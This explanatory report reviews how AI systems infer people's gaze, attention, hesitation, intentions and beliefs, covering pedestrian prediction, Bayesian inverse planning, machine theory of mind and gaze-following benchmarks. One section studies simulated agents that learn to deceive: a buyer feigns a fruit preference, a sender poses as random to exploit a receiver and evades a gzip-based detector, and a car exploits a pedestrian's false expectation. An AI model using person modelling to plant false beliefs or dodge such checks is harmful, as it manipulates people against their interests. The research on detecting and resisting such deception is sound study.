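# Can AI systems learn to model the attention and intentions of people near them?

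## What there is to infer: gaze, attention, hesitation, intention and belief

Machines that work near people increasingly act on estimates about them. A self-driving car estimates whether a pedestrian is about to cross, a factory robot estimates whether the worker beside it is ready for the next part, and a chatbot estimates whether its user has followed the explanation. Researchers in computer vision, robotics, psychology and language technology study such estimates, but they use the same few words for different things. A street scene helps to distinguish them.

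A person stands at the kerb near a bus stop, glances at the traffic, steps into the road, stops, and steps back. An approaching car has begun to slow. The movement would look much the same whether the person wanted to cross but changed their mind, leaned out to check for the bus, or stepped out to signal to the driver. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) notes that pedestrians may abandon a tentative crossing and retreat when the gap between cars looks too small. *A qualitative focus groups study* reports a survey in which 84% of pedestrians said they try to catch the driver's eye when they want to cross, and 9% said they step into the road.

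### Six words for one scene

Gaze is the direction or target of the eyes. It can differ from the direction of the head, since someone may face the bus stop and look sideways at the cars. Gaze following means working out from an image or video which point or object a person is looking at. Of the things to infer in the scene, gaze comes closest to something an instrument can measure. Researchers usually use an eye tracker to get the ground truth, which is the answer they check a system's guess against. This answer is still an estimate. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that software calculates gaze direction from a picture of the eye, and that changing the settings can alter how long the eye seems to have rested on a spot.

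Attention is what a person is currently taking in and processing, and where they look does not always show it. In the study *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last case contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. People can also stare at one object while attending to another at the edge of their vision, which *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm* describes as covert attention.

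No instrument measures attention directly, so researchers use a proxy, such as how long the eyes rest on something, how fast the person reacts, or what the person says afterwards. Gaze is often a decent proxy. Hooge and colleagues quote the psychologist Keith Rayner's view that, in the tasks he studied, people mostly attend to the place they are looking at or the place they will look at next. But the exceptions matter a great deal for a car. *Microsaccades Distinguish Looking From Seeing* gives the example of a driver who is looking at a traffic light that has turned green but does not move. A pedestrian can likewise look at an oncoming car without noticing it.

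Hesitation is a pause, slowing or reversal in action or speech that may show that a person is undecided. The word covers both the visible behavior and the hidden indecision, and it is easy to measure the behavior but report indecision. *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Forecasting at Unsignalized Intersections Using Naturalistic Trajectories* treats a marked drop in walking speed before crossing as apparent hesitation. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026), a study of people assembling parts with a robot, counts a slow hand as hesitation only while the person and the robot are partway through a joint operation. This stricter rule is sensible because a hand also lies still when the job is done.

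Even a real pause can have more than one cause. In the virtual-reality experiment in *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), pedestrians waited longer when containers blocked their view, probably because they could not tell what was coming, though they may have been sure they wanted to cross. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) points out that people also pause for the benefit of others, to settle who goes first or to soften a commitment. A recording of someone's speed can therefore show that they paused, but not whether they were undecided. To find that out, researchers need the person's own account or, failing that, the judgement of people who watched.

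Intention is a person's present aim to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates an intention for the future from the intention with which someone acts. The person at the kerb may intend to cross in a minute but have done nothing about it yet, in which case no camera could detect the intention. If the person has stepped down, they may have done so to cross or to see the bus.

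An action is what a person observably does, and action prediction means forecasting it, whatever the person intends. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, complain that traffic researchers confuse intention with action. In many papers, researchers say they will predict "intention" but actually predict crossings. Rasouli and Kotseruba give the example of someone who wants to reach a shop across the street. That person still wants to cross while waiting for a gap in traffic, so a system that reports "intends to cross" can be right even if the person doesn't move.

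Crossing the road and intending to cross it require different evidence. A recording shows whether someone crossed, provided the researchers define what counts as crossing. In the collections of traffic video that Rasouli and Kotseruba used, only crossing in front of the car with the camera counts, so a person who waited for the car to pass and then crossed would be labelled as not crossing. For intention, the best available evidence is the person's own report, which may be neater than what they thought at the time, or other people's judgement. One of those collections uses the averaged opinions of viewers as its intention labels.

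Belief is what the person takes to be true. The person at the kerb may have stepped back because they thought the car would not stop, when it was already braking. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) mentions a similar case, a pedestrian who walks fast while looking at a phone and may not be aware of the car. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from these. Psychologists often probe it with a false-belief test, in which the right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes rather than on what is true. A story's writer can stipulate what a character believes, but on a street somebody has to ask the person, or an experimenter has to control what each person could have seen.

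### Predicting, inferring and using

A car that responds well to a person at the kerb might be doing any of three things. It might predict behaviour, for example that the person will not step out in the next three seconds. It might infer the hidden state behind the behaviour, for example that the person wants to cross and has not noticed the car slowing. Or it might use its predictions or inferences to choose well, for instance by stopping early enough for the person to see that it is safe. A machine can have some of these abilities without the others, though people tend to assume they occur together because in other people they usually do.

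A system can predict what people will do without inferring what they intend. If it has learned that people who step back near a bus stop seldom cross, it could predict this case correctly with no notion of buses, waiting or wanting. A shortcut is a cue like this one, which usually goes with the right answer and lets a system score well without having the ability being tested. An observer may not be able to tell whether a system is using a shortcut or inferring intentions. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives the example of someone who opens a door for a colleague. That person may have thought about what the colleague wants, or may always open doors, and neither the colleague nor an onlooker can tell which.

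In this report, a person model is a system's estimate, explicit or internal, of one person's attention, intentions or beliefs. One way to build such an estimate is inverse planning, in which the system works out which goals would make the observed behaviour sensible and can assign a probability to each. Even a correct inference can give a poor forecast, because people often fail to do what they intend.

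A system can also predict what someone will do without using that prediction. The clearest demonstration comes from language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had several of them play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. But it scored about 0.97 points per round less than perfect play, and a player choosing moves at random would score 1.0 less. If the model had acted on its own predictions, the gap would have been about 0.05.

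Riemer and colleagues drew from this a distinction between literal and functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict correctly what another agent thinks or does, which they measure by prediction error. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour well to that agent, which they measure by regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible response. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the distance between the two a "knowing-doing gap", and *DialToM* (2026) includes separate tasks for them in a test about conversations. Llama-2 is long out of date, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but the reason for measuring both abilities still holds.

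In the same experiment, however, a very simple program that kept tables of earlier moves predicted 97.4% of the opponent's moves and fell only 0.08 points per round short of perfect play. On this measure its functional theory of mind was excellent, although it contained nothing one would call an idea of another mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the ability by the problem it solves and do not require an explicit model of the other agent. That definition is reasonable for an engineer, but it means that adapting well to another agent is no better than predicting its moves well as proof that a system has worked out what someone believes or wants.

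### What a score means

Many of the systems that researchers test on street scenes, or on films of people at work, are vision-language models, which produce text like a language model but also take images or video as input. Researchers may test such a model as it is or fine-tune it first, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one task, such as a few thousand clips of pedestrians, each labeled with its outcome. A fine-tuned model usually does better on similar clips, but this improvement doesn't show whether it has learned to interpret pedestrians' behavior or has picked up patterns specific to those clips.

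An accuracy percentage means little without something to compare it with. The chance baseline is the score that random guessing would earn, which is one in three when predicting a move in rock-paper-scissors and one in two on a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The base rate is how common an outcome is in the data, before considering evidence about a particular case. When one outcome is much more common than the other, a useless system can score well by always predicting it. In one of the two video collections that Rasouli and Kotseruba used, 499 of the 1,781 pedestrians in the action-prediction task, or 28%, crossed in front of the car. A program that always answered "will not cross" would be right for 72% of them, far better than a coin toss, but would miss every pedestrian who crossed.

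### Cooperation and manipulation

If a system can tell that someone is unsure, and what they are unsure about, it could use that knowledge to help or harm them. Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation as agents seeking ways to improve their joint welfare, and they put understanding other agents first among the abilities it requires. They also warn that the same understanding can help an agent coerce others, because it can reveal their weak points.

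*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) sets up both a cooperative and a deceptive use of person modeling. In its more demanding condition, a vision-language model represents what another participant believes and tries to influence that belief through nonverbal signals. It should make these signals as easy to read as possible when the two are cooperating, and send misleading ones when they are competing for a reward. Both tasks need the same kind of person model. In the simpler condition, the model acts on its own preferences without considering how the other participant will interpret its actions, so it cannot deliberately deceive.

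Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, against or regardless of that person's interests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line. It describes rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons that a person can weigh, and manipulation as getting around the capacity to weigh them. Some philosophers prefer to define manipulation as hidden influence, but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, and people still call them manipulative.

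Two salespeople in a computer shop watch a customer pick up a laptop, look at the price, put it down and pick it up again. Both guess correctly that the customer has doubts about the battery. One asks about it, explains that the battery lasts about six hours, and adds that another model would suit long train journeys better. The other says that this is the last one in stock and that somebody is coming for it at five, so it would be best to pay now. Their models of the customer are identical, so they would get the same mark on a test of how well they read customers, even though one helped the customer think about the purchase and the other pressed for a decision before the customer had time to think.

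If somebody really is coming at five, the customer may well want to know, and the salesperson who says so is giving them ordinary information. Mentioning the deadline becomes manipulative when the salesperson does it to keep the customer's doubt from being considered. The customer may notice this and give in anyway, a case that a definition of manipulation as hidden influence would struggle to cover. A salesperson who does answer the doubt can still mislead the customer by mentioning only the facts that favour the sale.

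Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process, which is present whenever someone subverts another person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which may never come. Rushing the customer is therefore still harmful in process even if the customer ends up loving the laptop. The definition above covers only influence "against or regardless of that person's interests", so it leaves out a salesperson who rushes the customer sincerely for the customer's own good. Many philosophers would call that manipulation too. The omission is a real weakness, though perhaps a smaller one for commercial software, which may be rewarded for a sale or for screen time whether or not the user benefits.

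Intent is also an awkward concept to apply when the influencer is software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists four axes along which notions of manipulation vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives are often easier to establish than intent. A recommender system, which chooses what a user sees next, can have an incentive to make its users more predictable if that raises engagement, even if none of its designers wanted this.

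## Theory: inferring a goal from behaviour, and what the inference can be used for

A camera can record that the person at the kerb stepped out, stopped and stepped back. To infer a goal from these movements, a machine also needs an account of how goals produce movements. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) develops one mathematically. Its opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be heading erratically for the place she always meant to reach, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. All three explanations fit what an onlooker saw, so the onlooker has to judge which fits best.

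### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning runs ordinary planning backwards, from actions to goals. Baker and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, or how likely the goal was before the person did anything. P(behaviour | goal) is the likelihood, or how probable the behaviour would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each goal on a list, then scales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal after seeing the behaviour.

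The likelihood is based on the assumption that people plan fairly well. Given a goal, each available action has a value, which is higher if the action leads to the goal with less effort. The person takes an action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so better actions are more common but worse ones still happen. β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions. If one action is worth 1 point more than the only alternative, someone with β = 2 takes it 88% of the time and someone with β = 0.5 takes it 62% of the time. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely.

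To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants a dot moving through small mazes with three marked goals. They paused the animation partway and asked the participants to rate how likely each goal was. A version of the model in which the dot can change its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version with one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82. But a crude rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96.

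The crude rule went wrong mainly on paths where the dot had gone round a wall with a gap in it. A dot heading for goal B would have used the gap, so participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. The rule uses only the last move, so it rated them about equal. On most paths a shortcut does about as well as inverse planning, and only carefully built cases can distinguish them. The experimenters also drew the paths themselves, so the correlations measure agreement with human observers and don't show that the observers, or the model, would be right about a real pedestrian.

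How a system interprets a pause or reversal depends partly on which explanations its designer has allowed. A model that assumes one fixed goal can treat a reversal only as noise, while a model that lets goals change can treat it as a change of mind.

### The kerb in numbers

Suppose a car's software considers two possible goals for a person at the kerb, crossing the road and waiting for a bus. Someone who wants to cross is more likely to glance at the traffic. They are also more likely to step back onto the kerb, because they step off it more often.

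| Goal | Prior | Chance of a glance | After the glance | Chance of a step back | After the step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the road | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Wait for a bus | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

For the glance, the products are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.70 and 0.30. For the step back, the products are 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03, and 0.14 is about 82% of their sum, 0.17.

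So the hesitation has made it more likely that the person wants to cross, but less likely that they will cross right now. Baker and colleagues forecast the next action by averaging the forecasts under each goal, weighted by the probability of that goal. If, just after the glance, a person who wants to cross has a 50% chance of stepping out within two seconds and a person waiting for a bus has a 2% chance, the forecast is about 36%. If these chances are 10% and 1% just after a step back, the forecast falls to about 8%. A system that reports a single "crossing intention" score cannot express both changes.

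The direction of the first change depends on the likelihoods. If people waiting at this stop often lean out to look for the bus, their chance of stepping back might be 0.3. The same step back would then lower the probability of crossing from 0.70 to about 0.61. A designer would need to know what people do at that stop, because thinking about hesitation in general can't settle the direction.

### Adding beliefs

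The calculation so far assumes that the person knows what the car is doing. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) dropped this kind of assumption and inferred wants and beliefs together. In their example, a student leaves the office to find lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. The student walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The natural conclusion is that the student hoped to find the Mexican truck, which is in neither spot.

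Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, break the likelihood into steps. The student sees whatever is in the line of sight, revises earlier beliefs, and then chooses actions that suit those beliefs and the student's desires. For every combination of beliefs and desires, the observer assigns a probability to each step and multiplies the probabilities.

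In the 2011 experiment, the model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For a simpler version, which assumed that the student always knew where every truck was, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.11. The full model's results were similar in the 2017 study, at 0.91 and 0.78 over 73 scenarios. A rule using only cues from the student's movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but much worse on desires, at 0.62. In a further test, participants had to infer the locations of food carts they could not see from the way someone searched for them. The correlation with their judgements was 0.91 for the full model and 0.61 for the movement rule.

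These scores come from conditions that suit the method. Five of the paths in the 2011 experiment made no sense under any combination of belief and desire, and they produced most of the model's largest errors. The 2017 analysis left out five such scenarios. A car would have to handle such cases, because pedestrians do senseless things fairly often.

The model in the 2017 study also draws an inference from a pause. If the student rounds the building and pauses briefly where the Lebanese truck is visible, the model treats the pause as weak evidence that the student had hoped for something else. If the spot is empty, the same pause is not evidence of which of the two missing trucks the student wanted.

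At the kerb, this approach lets the software estimate whether the person has noticed that the car is slowing. Suppose half of the people who want to cross have noticed and step back 5% of the time, while the other half have not noticed and step back 35% of the time. The average is still 20%, as in the table, but the 0.82 now splits into about 0.72 for "wants to cross and has not noticed" and 0.10 for "wants to cross and has noticed". This is more useful to the car because it suggests braking earlier or more visibly. A model that assumed the person knew everything could explain the step back only by what the person wanted.

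Researchers have applied the same reasoning to other judgements about people. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how an observer decides whether one agent is helping or hindering another. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses this reasoning to interpret sentences about what someone believes.

### When the right goal is missing

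Now suppose the person is instead waiting for a friend to collect them, and keeps stepping out to see whether an approaching car is the right one, then stepping back so that it can pull in. They might glance at the traffic with probability 0.9 and step back with probability 0.6. With only crossing and waiting for a bus on its list of goals, the software assigns a probability of 0.82 to crossing. If the list also included waiting for a lift, with a prior of 0.2 and the other two priors reduced in proportion, the software would assign about 0.67 to waiting for a lift and 0.28 to crossing.

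More evidence makes the estimate worse. If the person glances and steps back a second time, and the software treats this as fresh evidence, its estimate for crossing rises to 0.97. Bayes' rule compares only the listed goals and makes their probabilities add up to 1, even if none of them explains the behaviour well. Crossing gives the whole sequence a probability of only about 2%, against 29% for the missing goal, but waiting for a bus gives it a far lower one, so crossing ends up with nearly all the probability. The section on deployed systems describes real cars whose software also lacked the right goal.

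One possible safeguard is to check how surprising the behaviour is under even the best-fitting goal on the list. This is hard because any long sequence of actions is improbable in its details. The software has to test whether the behaviour is typical of a person with that goal, which requires a good model of what such people do.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

A complete list would still leave a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who can predict everything a person will do. They divide the person into a reward function, which records how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always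 choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

In the formula exp(β × value), reversing the sign of β and of all the values leaves every prediction the same, because their product doesn't change. A person who wants to cross and usually picks the better action therefore moves exactly like a person who wants to stay put and usually picks the worse one. Doubling β and halving the values also leaves the predictions the same, so someone hesitating at the kerb might want to cross only slightly and be choosing carefully, or want to strongly and be choosing carelessly.

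Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not help to prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program could write out. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, for instance that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed rules, or that at every moment they wanted to do exactly what they did. The sensible explanation is also about as simple as the same explanation with all its wants reversed. This argument is less formal than the proof, since it depends on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, which has no settled definition.

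The ambiguity is harmless for a car that only has to predict people's behaviour, because all these explanations lead to the same predictions. It matters once a machine tries to give people what they want, because the explanations then imply different and sometimes opposite actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the machine needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about wants or planning that observation cannot supply. People evidently have some, since they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. Fairly modest assumptions help a lot at the kerb. Requiring β to be positive rules out a person who always aims for the worst outcome, and limiting the list of possible goals to ordinary errands rules out a person who wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite earlier work that infers particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. This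 is better than treating every mistake as random noise, which can make a repeated mistake look like a preference.

A machine can also get evidence by asking the person. The answer is itself behaviour, and to use it the machine must assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is reasonable for a pedestrian who says "I was only looking for the bus", but less safe for someone who has been scrolling through videos until two in the morning and says they are enjoying it. Their behaviour could show either what they want or a failure to do what they want, and a company that sells advertising has a reason to prefer the first interpretation.

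### Learning a person model from examples

An inverse planner needs somebody to write down the possible goals, the costs and a theory of how people plan. A neural network can instead learn to predict behaviour from many examples. Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a well-known example, ToMnet, in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). One part of the network turns an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes the agent's character. A second part turns the agent's current episode into another list, and a third uses both lists to predict what the agent will do next.

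ToMnet learns on two timescales. Over the course of training, it learns what agents generally do, which Rabinowitz and colleagues call its general theory of mind. It then uses a few observations of a new agent to form a description specific to that agent. When trained on artificial agents that could see only part of their surroundings, it also learned implicitly that such agents can hold false beliefs, though nobody had programmed it with a concept of belief.

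*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) notes that ToMnet needs a lot of training data but worked well on kinds of agent it had not been trained on. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, so one network can predict several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different observers.

The two approaches tend to have different weaknesses. An inverse planner can make forecasts for a street it has no data about, as long as its assumptions hold there. ToMnet can learn habits and systematic errors that no designer thought to include, but it may also learn shortcuts. Its output is also harder to inspect, because it is a list of numbers with no labels such as "wants to cross" or "has not noticed the car". Researchers can generate as many examples as they like with artificial agents, but recordings of people whose beliefs are known are scarce. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies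 to learned models. ToMnet can predict behaviour without separating what people want from the mistakes they make, but someone who uses its predictions to help people still has to separate the two.

### Two cars with the same estimate

Suppose two cars each estimate a 0.82 probability that the person at the kerb wants to cross. Stopping would delay either car by 5 seconds. If the car does not stop, a person who wants to cross waits an extra 20 seconds.

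The first car counts everyone's time equally. Driving on has an expected loss of 0.82 × 20, or about 16 seconds, so it stops. The second car counts only its own time. It predicts that if it edges forward, a person who has just stepped back will give way again 95% of the time. In the remaining cases it brakes and loses 8 seconds. That is an average loss of only 0.4 seconds, so the car edges forward. It gains more by doing this when it estimates that the person is more timid.

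The first car resembles the machine in an assistance game, a formal model with two players, a person and a machine. Both score by how well things go for the person, but only the person knows what that involves. The machine has to learn it from what the person does, so it has a reason to wait, ask, or make it easy for the person to show what they want. A real car must also consider its passengers and other traffic, so it is never purely assisting one pedestrian.

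The second car would in fact brake, but it relies on the pedestrian's false expectation that it will not. The computer scientist Nitay Alon has studied this kind of influence in simulated games. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) point out in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that when two agents share a goal, neither gains by hiding information, so one often influences the other by revealing something it did not know. When their interests conflict, an agent that can predict how the other will interpret its actions may do better by planting a false belief.

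### Manipulation, suspicion and a defence

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller watches, infers by inverse planning which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets the prices for a second purchase. A buyer with no theory of mind takes whichever fruit is worth more to it after accounting for the walk. A buyer that models the seller can also work out how its first choice will affect the prices.

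For example, suppose the buyer values an apple at 7 and an orange at 3, and subtracts 6 for the walk to the apple and 4 for the walk to the orange. The apple is then worth 1 and the orange −1, so going to the orange first leaves the buyer 2 worse off. If this persuades the seller to charge 3 for the next apple instead of 6, the buyer saves 3 and gains 1 overall.

The simulated buyer only maximised its reward, and it feigned interest in the less preferred fruit when doing so increased that reward. Nobody instructed it to deceive, and it gained nothing from deception itself. A seller that models this more sophisticated buyer learns to give less weight to what it sees, so its estimate moves less from the prior. In the AIhub interview *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026), Alon traces the idea to his four-year-old son. When asked whether he preferred television or a bedtime story, the boy guessed that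 his father would later threaten to take away his favourite, so he named the one he liked less.

Suspicion also has drawbacks. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) defines overmentalising as attributing a more complex intention to someone than they have. For example, if you wave to a friend in the street and they don't wave back because they haven't seen you, you might decide that they saw you and ignored you, or even that they followed you there to ignore you.

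Alon and colleagues simulated this with a repeated ultimatum game. In each round a sender proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the receiver rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A receiver that expects a scheming sender can protect itself against one. But when it meets a simple, sincere sender, it treats ordinary offers as tricks, overreacts and earns less. They suggest that something similar may contribute to paranoia, though their evidence comes from simulated agents, not patients. A car would make the equivalent mistake if it treated every pedestrian's step back as a bluff to make it stop.

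The defence in the ℵ-IPOMDP paper is meant for an observer whose list of possible goals omits the real one. A receiver in the ultimatum game believes that the sender is one of three types. One makes random offers, and the other two start low and raise their offers after a rejection, each up to its own limit. The real sender is a fourth type that models the receiver. It opens with a generous offer, which the two bargaining types would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so even a run of low offers does not count against the receiver's conclusion. Rejecting an offer also seems pointless, because a random sender would not change its offers in response. The sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, without the receiver noticing.

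Alon and colleagues argue that the receiver cannot solve this by more reasoning within its own model, because that model cannot represent an agent that models the receiver. They add two checks. The first tests whether the offers look typical of the supposed type, partly by compressing the record of offers with the file-compression program gzip, since a run of repeated offers compresses too well to be random. The second tests whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the expected range. If every type on the list has failed a check, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and rejects all further offers.

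This deliberately hurts both sides. The sender can predict the defence, so it varies its offers more to avoid triggering it. In one set of simulations, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%, but the sender still pretended to be random within the limits of the checks. With strict settings, the receiver sometimes mistook a truly random sender for a deceiver and lost money by refusing its offers. No single setting worked best against every kind of sender.

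*Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon's 2026 summary of this research, presents the defence as a way to avoid both too little and too much mentalising. The simulations show that deception can benefit an agent that models others, but not how strongly such agents influence real people, which the section on experiments on influence discusses. Alon and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, attaching a similar detector to the output of language models and blocking users who use them to manipulate others. The threat works in the game because the sender loses its own share when the receiver refuses. A pedestrian can't make the same threat to the car that edges forward, because refusing to cross lets the car go first.

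## Controlled photographs: can a machine tell where someone is looking?

The food-truck models in the last section used a map of the campus to infer what the student could see. A car or a robot must instead work out what a person is looking at from a camera image of their head, eyes and surroundings. Systems that predict whether pedestrians will cross can use such estimates, and so can systems that monitor drivers. Photographs are a good way to test this ability because an experimenter can tell someone where to look, take the picture, and know the right answer.

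### From a head to a map of likely targets

Gaze following combines two kinds of evidence. The head and eyes indicate a direction, and the rest of the scene shows what in that direction is likely to draw attention. Recasens, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Where are they looking?*, built a neural network with one part for each. One part receives a close-up of the head and the head's position in the picture, and maps the places in the person's line of sight. The other receives the whole picture and maps the things people tend to look at, such as balls and televisions. The network multiplies the two maps, so a television behind the person gets a low score even if it scores high on the second map.

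Later systems added further networks to estimate depth or body pose. Ryan, Bati and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-LLE*, removed most of this machinery. Their system needs a picture and a box around the head of the person in question, which a head detector can supply. It then works as follows:

1. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, divides the picture into a grid of 32 × 32 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. Ryan and colleagues keep this network frozen, meaning that training on gaze does not change it.
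2. Gaze-LLE adds a learned marker to the patches that contain the head, to show whose gaze it should follow.
3. Three transformer layers, which let every patch exchange information with every other, connect the head with objects that may be far away in the picture.
4. A small decoder turns the result into a 64 × 64 heatmap, in which each point has a score for how likely it is to be the target. The highest point is the system's answer.

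During training, Gaze-LLE adjusts its own layers until its heatmap resembles a small blur around the point a human labelled. When Ryan and colleagues removed the head marker, it still did well on pictures of one person. In pictures of groups, it tended to find a plausible target for someone, but not necessarily for the right person. So DINOv2's description of a picture already contains a good deal of information about heads and where they point, though nobody trained it for this.

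### What a human-level score on GazeFollow means

Researchers usually test such systems on GazeFollow, a collection of 122,143 everyday photographs showing 130,339 people, which Recasens and colleagues published with their network. Paid online workers marked each person's eyes and the point where they believed the person was looking. The 4,782 people in the test set have ten labels each.

The main score is the distance between the system's answer and the average of the ten labels, treating every picture as a square with sides of length 1. Random guesses score 0.484, always choosing the centre of the picture scores 0.313, and the 2015 network scored 0.190. By this measure, specialised systems are now as good as people. A single human annotator scores 0.096, and the larger version of Gaze-LLE had reached 0.099 by 2024. In November 2026, *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported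 0.091 for a small vision-language model trained on gaze.

But the labels record where the workers believed people were looking, and nobody asked the people in the photographs. Many of the heads are small and some are turned away, so the workers must often have guessed from the head and the scene. A system that makes the same guess is scored as correct. In everyday photographs the head and eyes mostly point the same way, so a system can do very well using head direction alone. The 2015 network gave reliable results even when only the back of the head was visible. Harari, Gao and colleagues (2016) noted in *Measuring and modeling the perception of natural and unconstrained gaze in humans* that it was unclear which parts of the face the network had used.

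People do use the eyes to judge where someone is looking. Harari and colleagues asked volunteers to look at one of 52 candles on a table while observers tried to tell which. Observers who saw a sharp strip around the eyes, with the rest of the face blurred, did about as well as those who saw the whole face. They were significantly less accurate when the volunteers wore dark sunglasses. Observers also did better face to face than with recordings, so the task is somewhat harder from a photograph for people too.

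Context also helps people judge where someone is looking. In *Gaze Perception in Humans and CNN-Based Model*, Han, Wang and Eckstein (2021) used pictures of students looking at a particular person, and edited that person out of some of them. The 100 online participants who saw the pictures without the person being looked at made left-to-right errors no smaller than those of a gaze-following network from 2020. Another 100 saw the pictures with that person visible and did clearly better than the network. Some of people's apparent skill at following eyes therefore comes from spotting what is worth looking at.

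Some datasets have more reliable labels. *GFIE* (2023) marks the target with a laser spot, and in GOO-Real, a set of shop scenes, people were told which products to look at. Gaze-LLE's error on GOO-Real was 0.175 when it had trained only on GazeFollow. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the difference in labels and to the shoppers rarely facing the camera. Reliable labels alone cannot show whether a system uses the eyes, though, because people usually turn their heads towards a product when they look at it. To test that, researchers need to photograph people whose heads and eyes point in different directions.

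### Pointing the head one way and the eyes another

*Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used 1,360 photographs of a man at a table with two, three or four objects on it. In the aligned photographs, he turned his head towards an object and looked at it. In the opposed ones, he kept his head still and moved only his eyes to another object. In the rest, he looked at the target however felt natural. Zhang and colleagues also varied the camera angle and the spacing of the objects. They pre-registered the study, publishing their design and planned analysis before running it.

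Each model had to choose the object from a list. It received every photograph 16 times with differently worded questions, for a total of 21,760 answers per model. Before the main study, Zhang and colleagues had tested 111 vision-language models on 900 other photographs, of two women looking naturally at objects. Guessing would have been right about 42% of the time, and 94 of the 111 models were not reliably better than that. The 59 human participants, who each judged 45 of these photographs, were right 89% of the time.

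The table gives the accuracy for natural poses. GPT-5.2 is an OpenAI model from December 2025, and Moondream2 is a small vision-language model from January 2025 with a special function for gaze.

| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| Moondream2 | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

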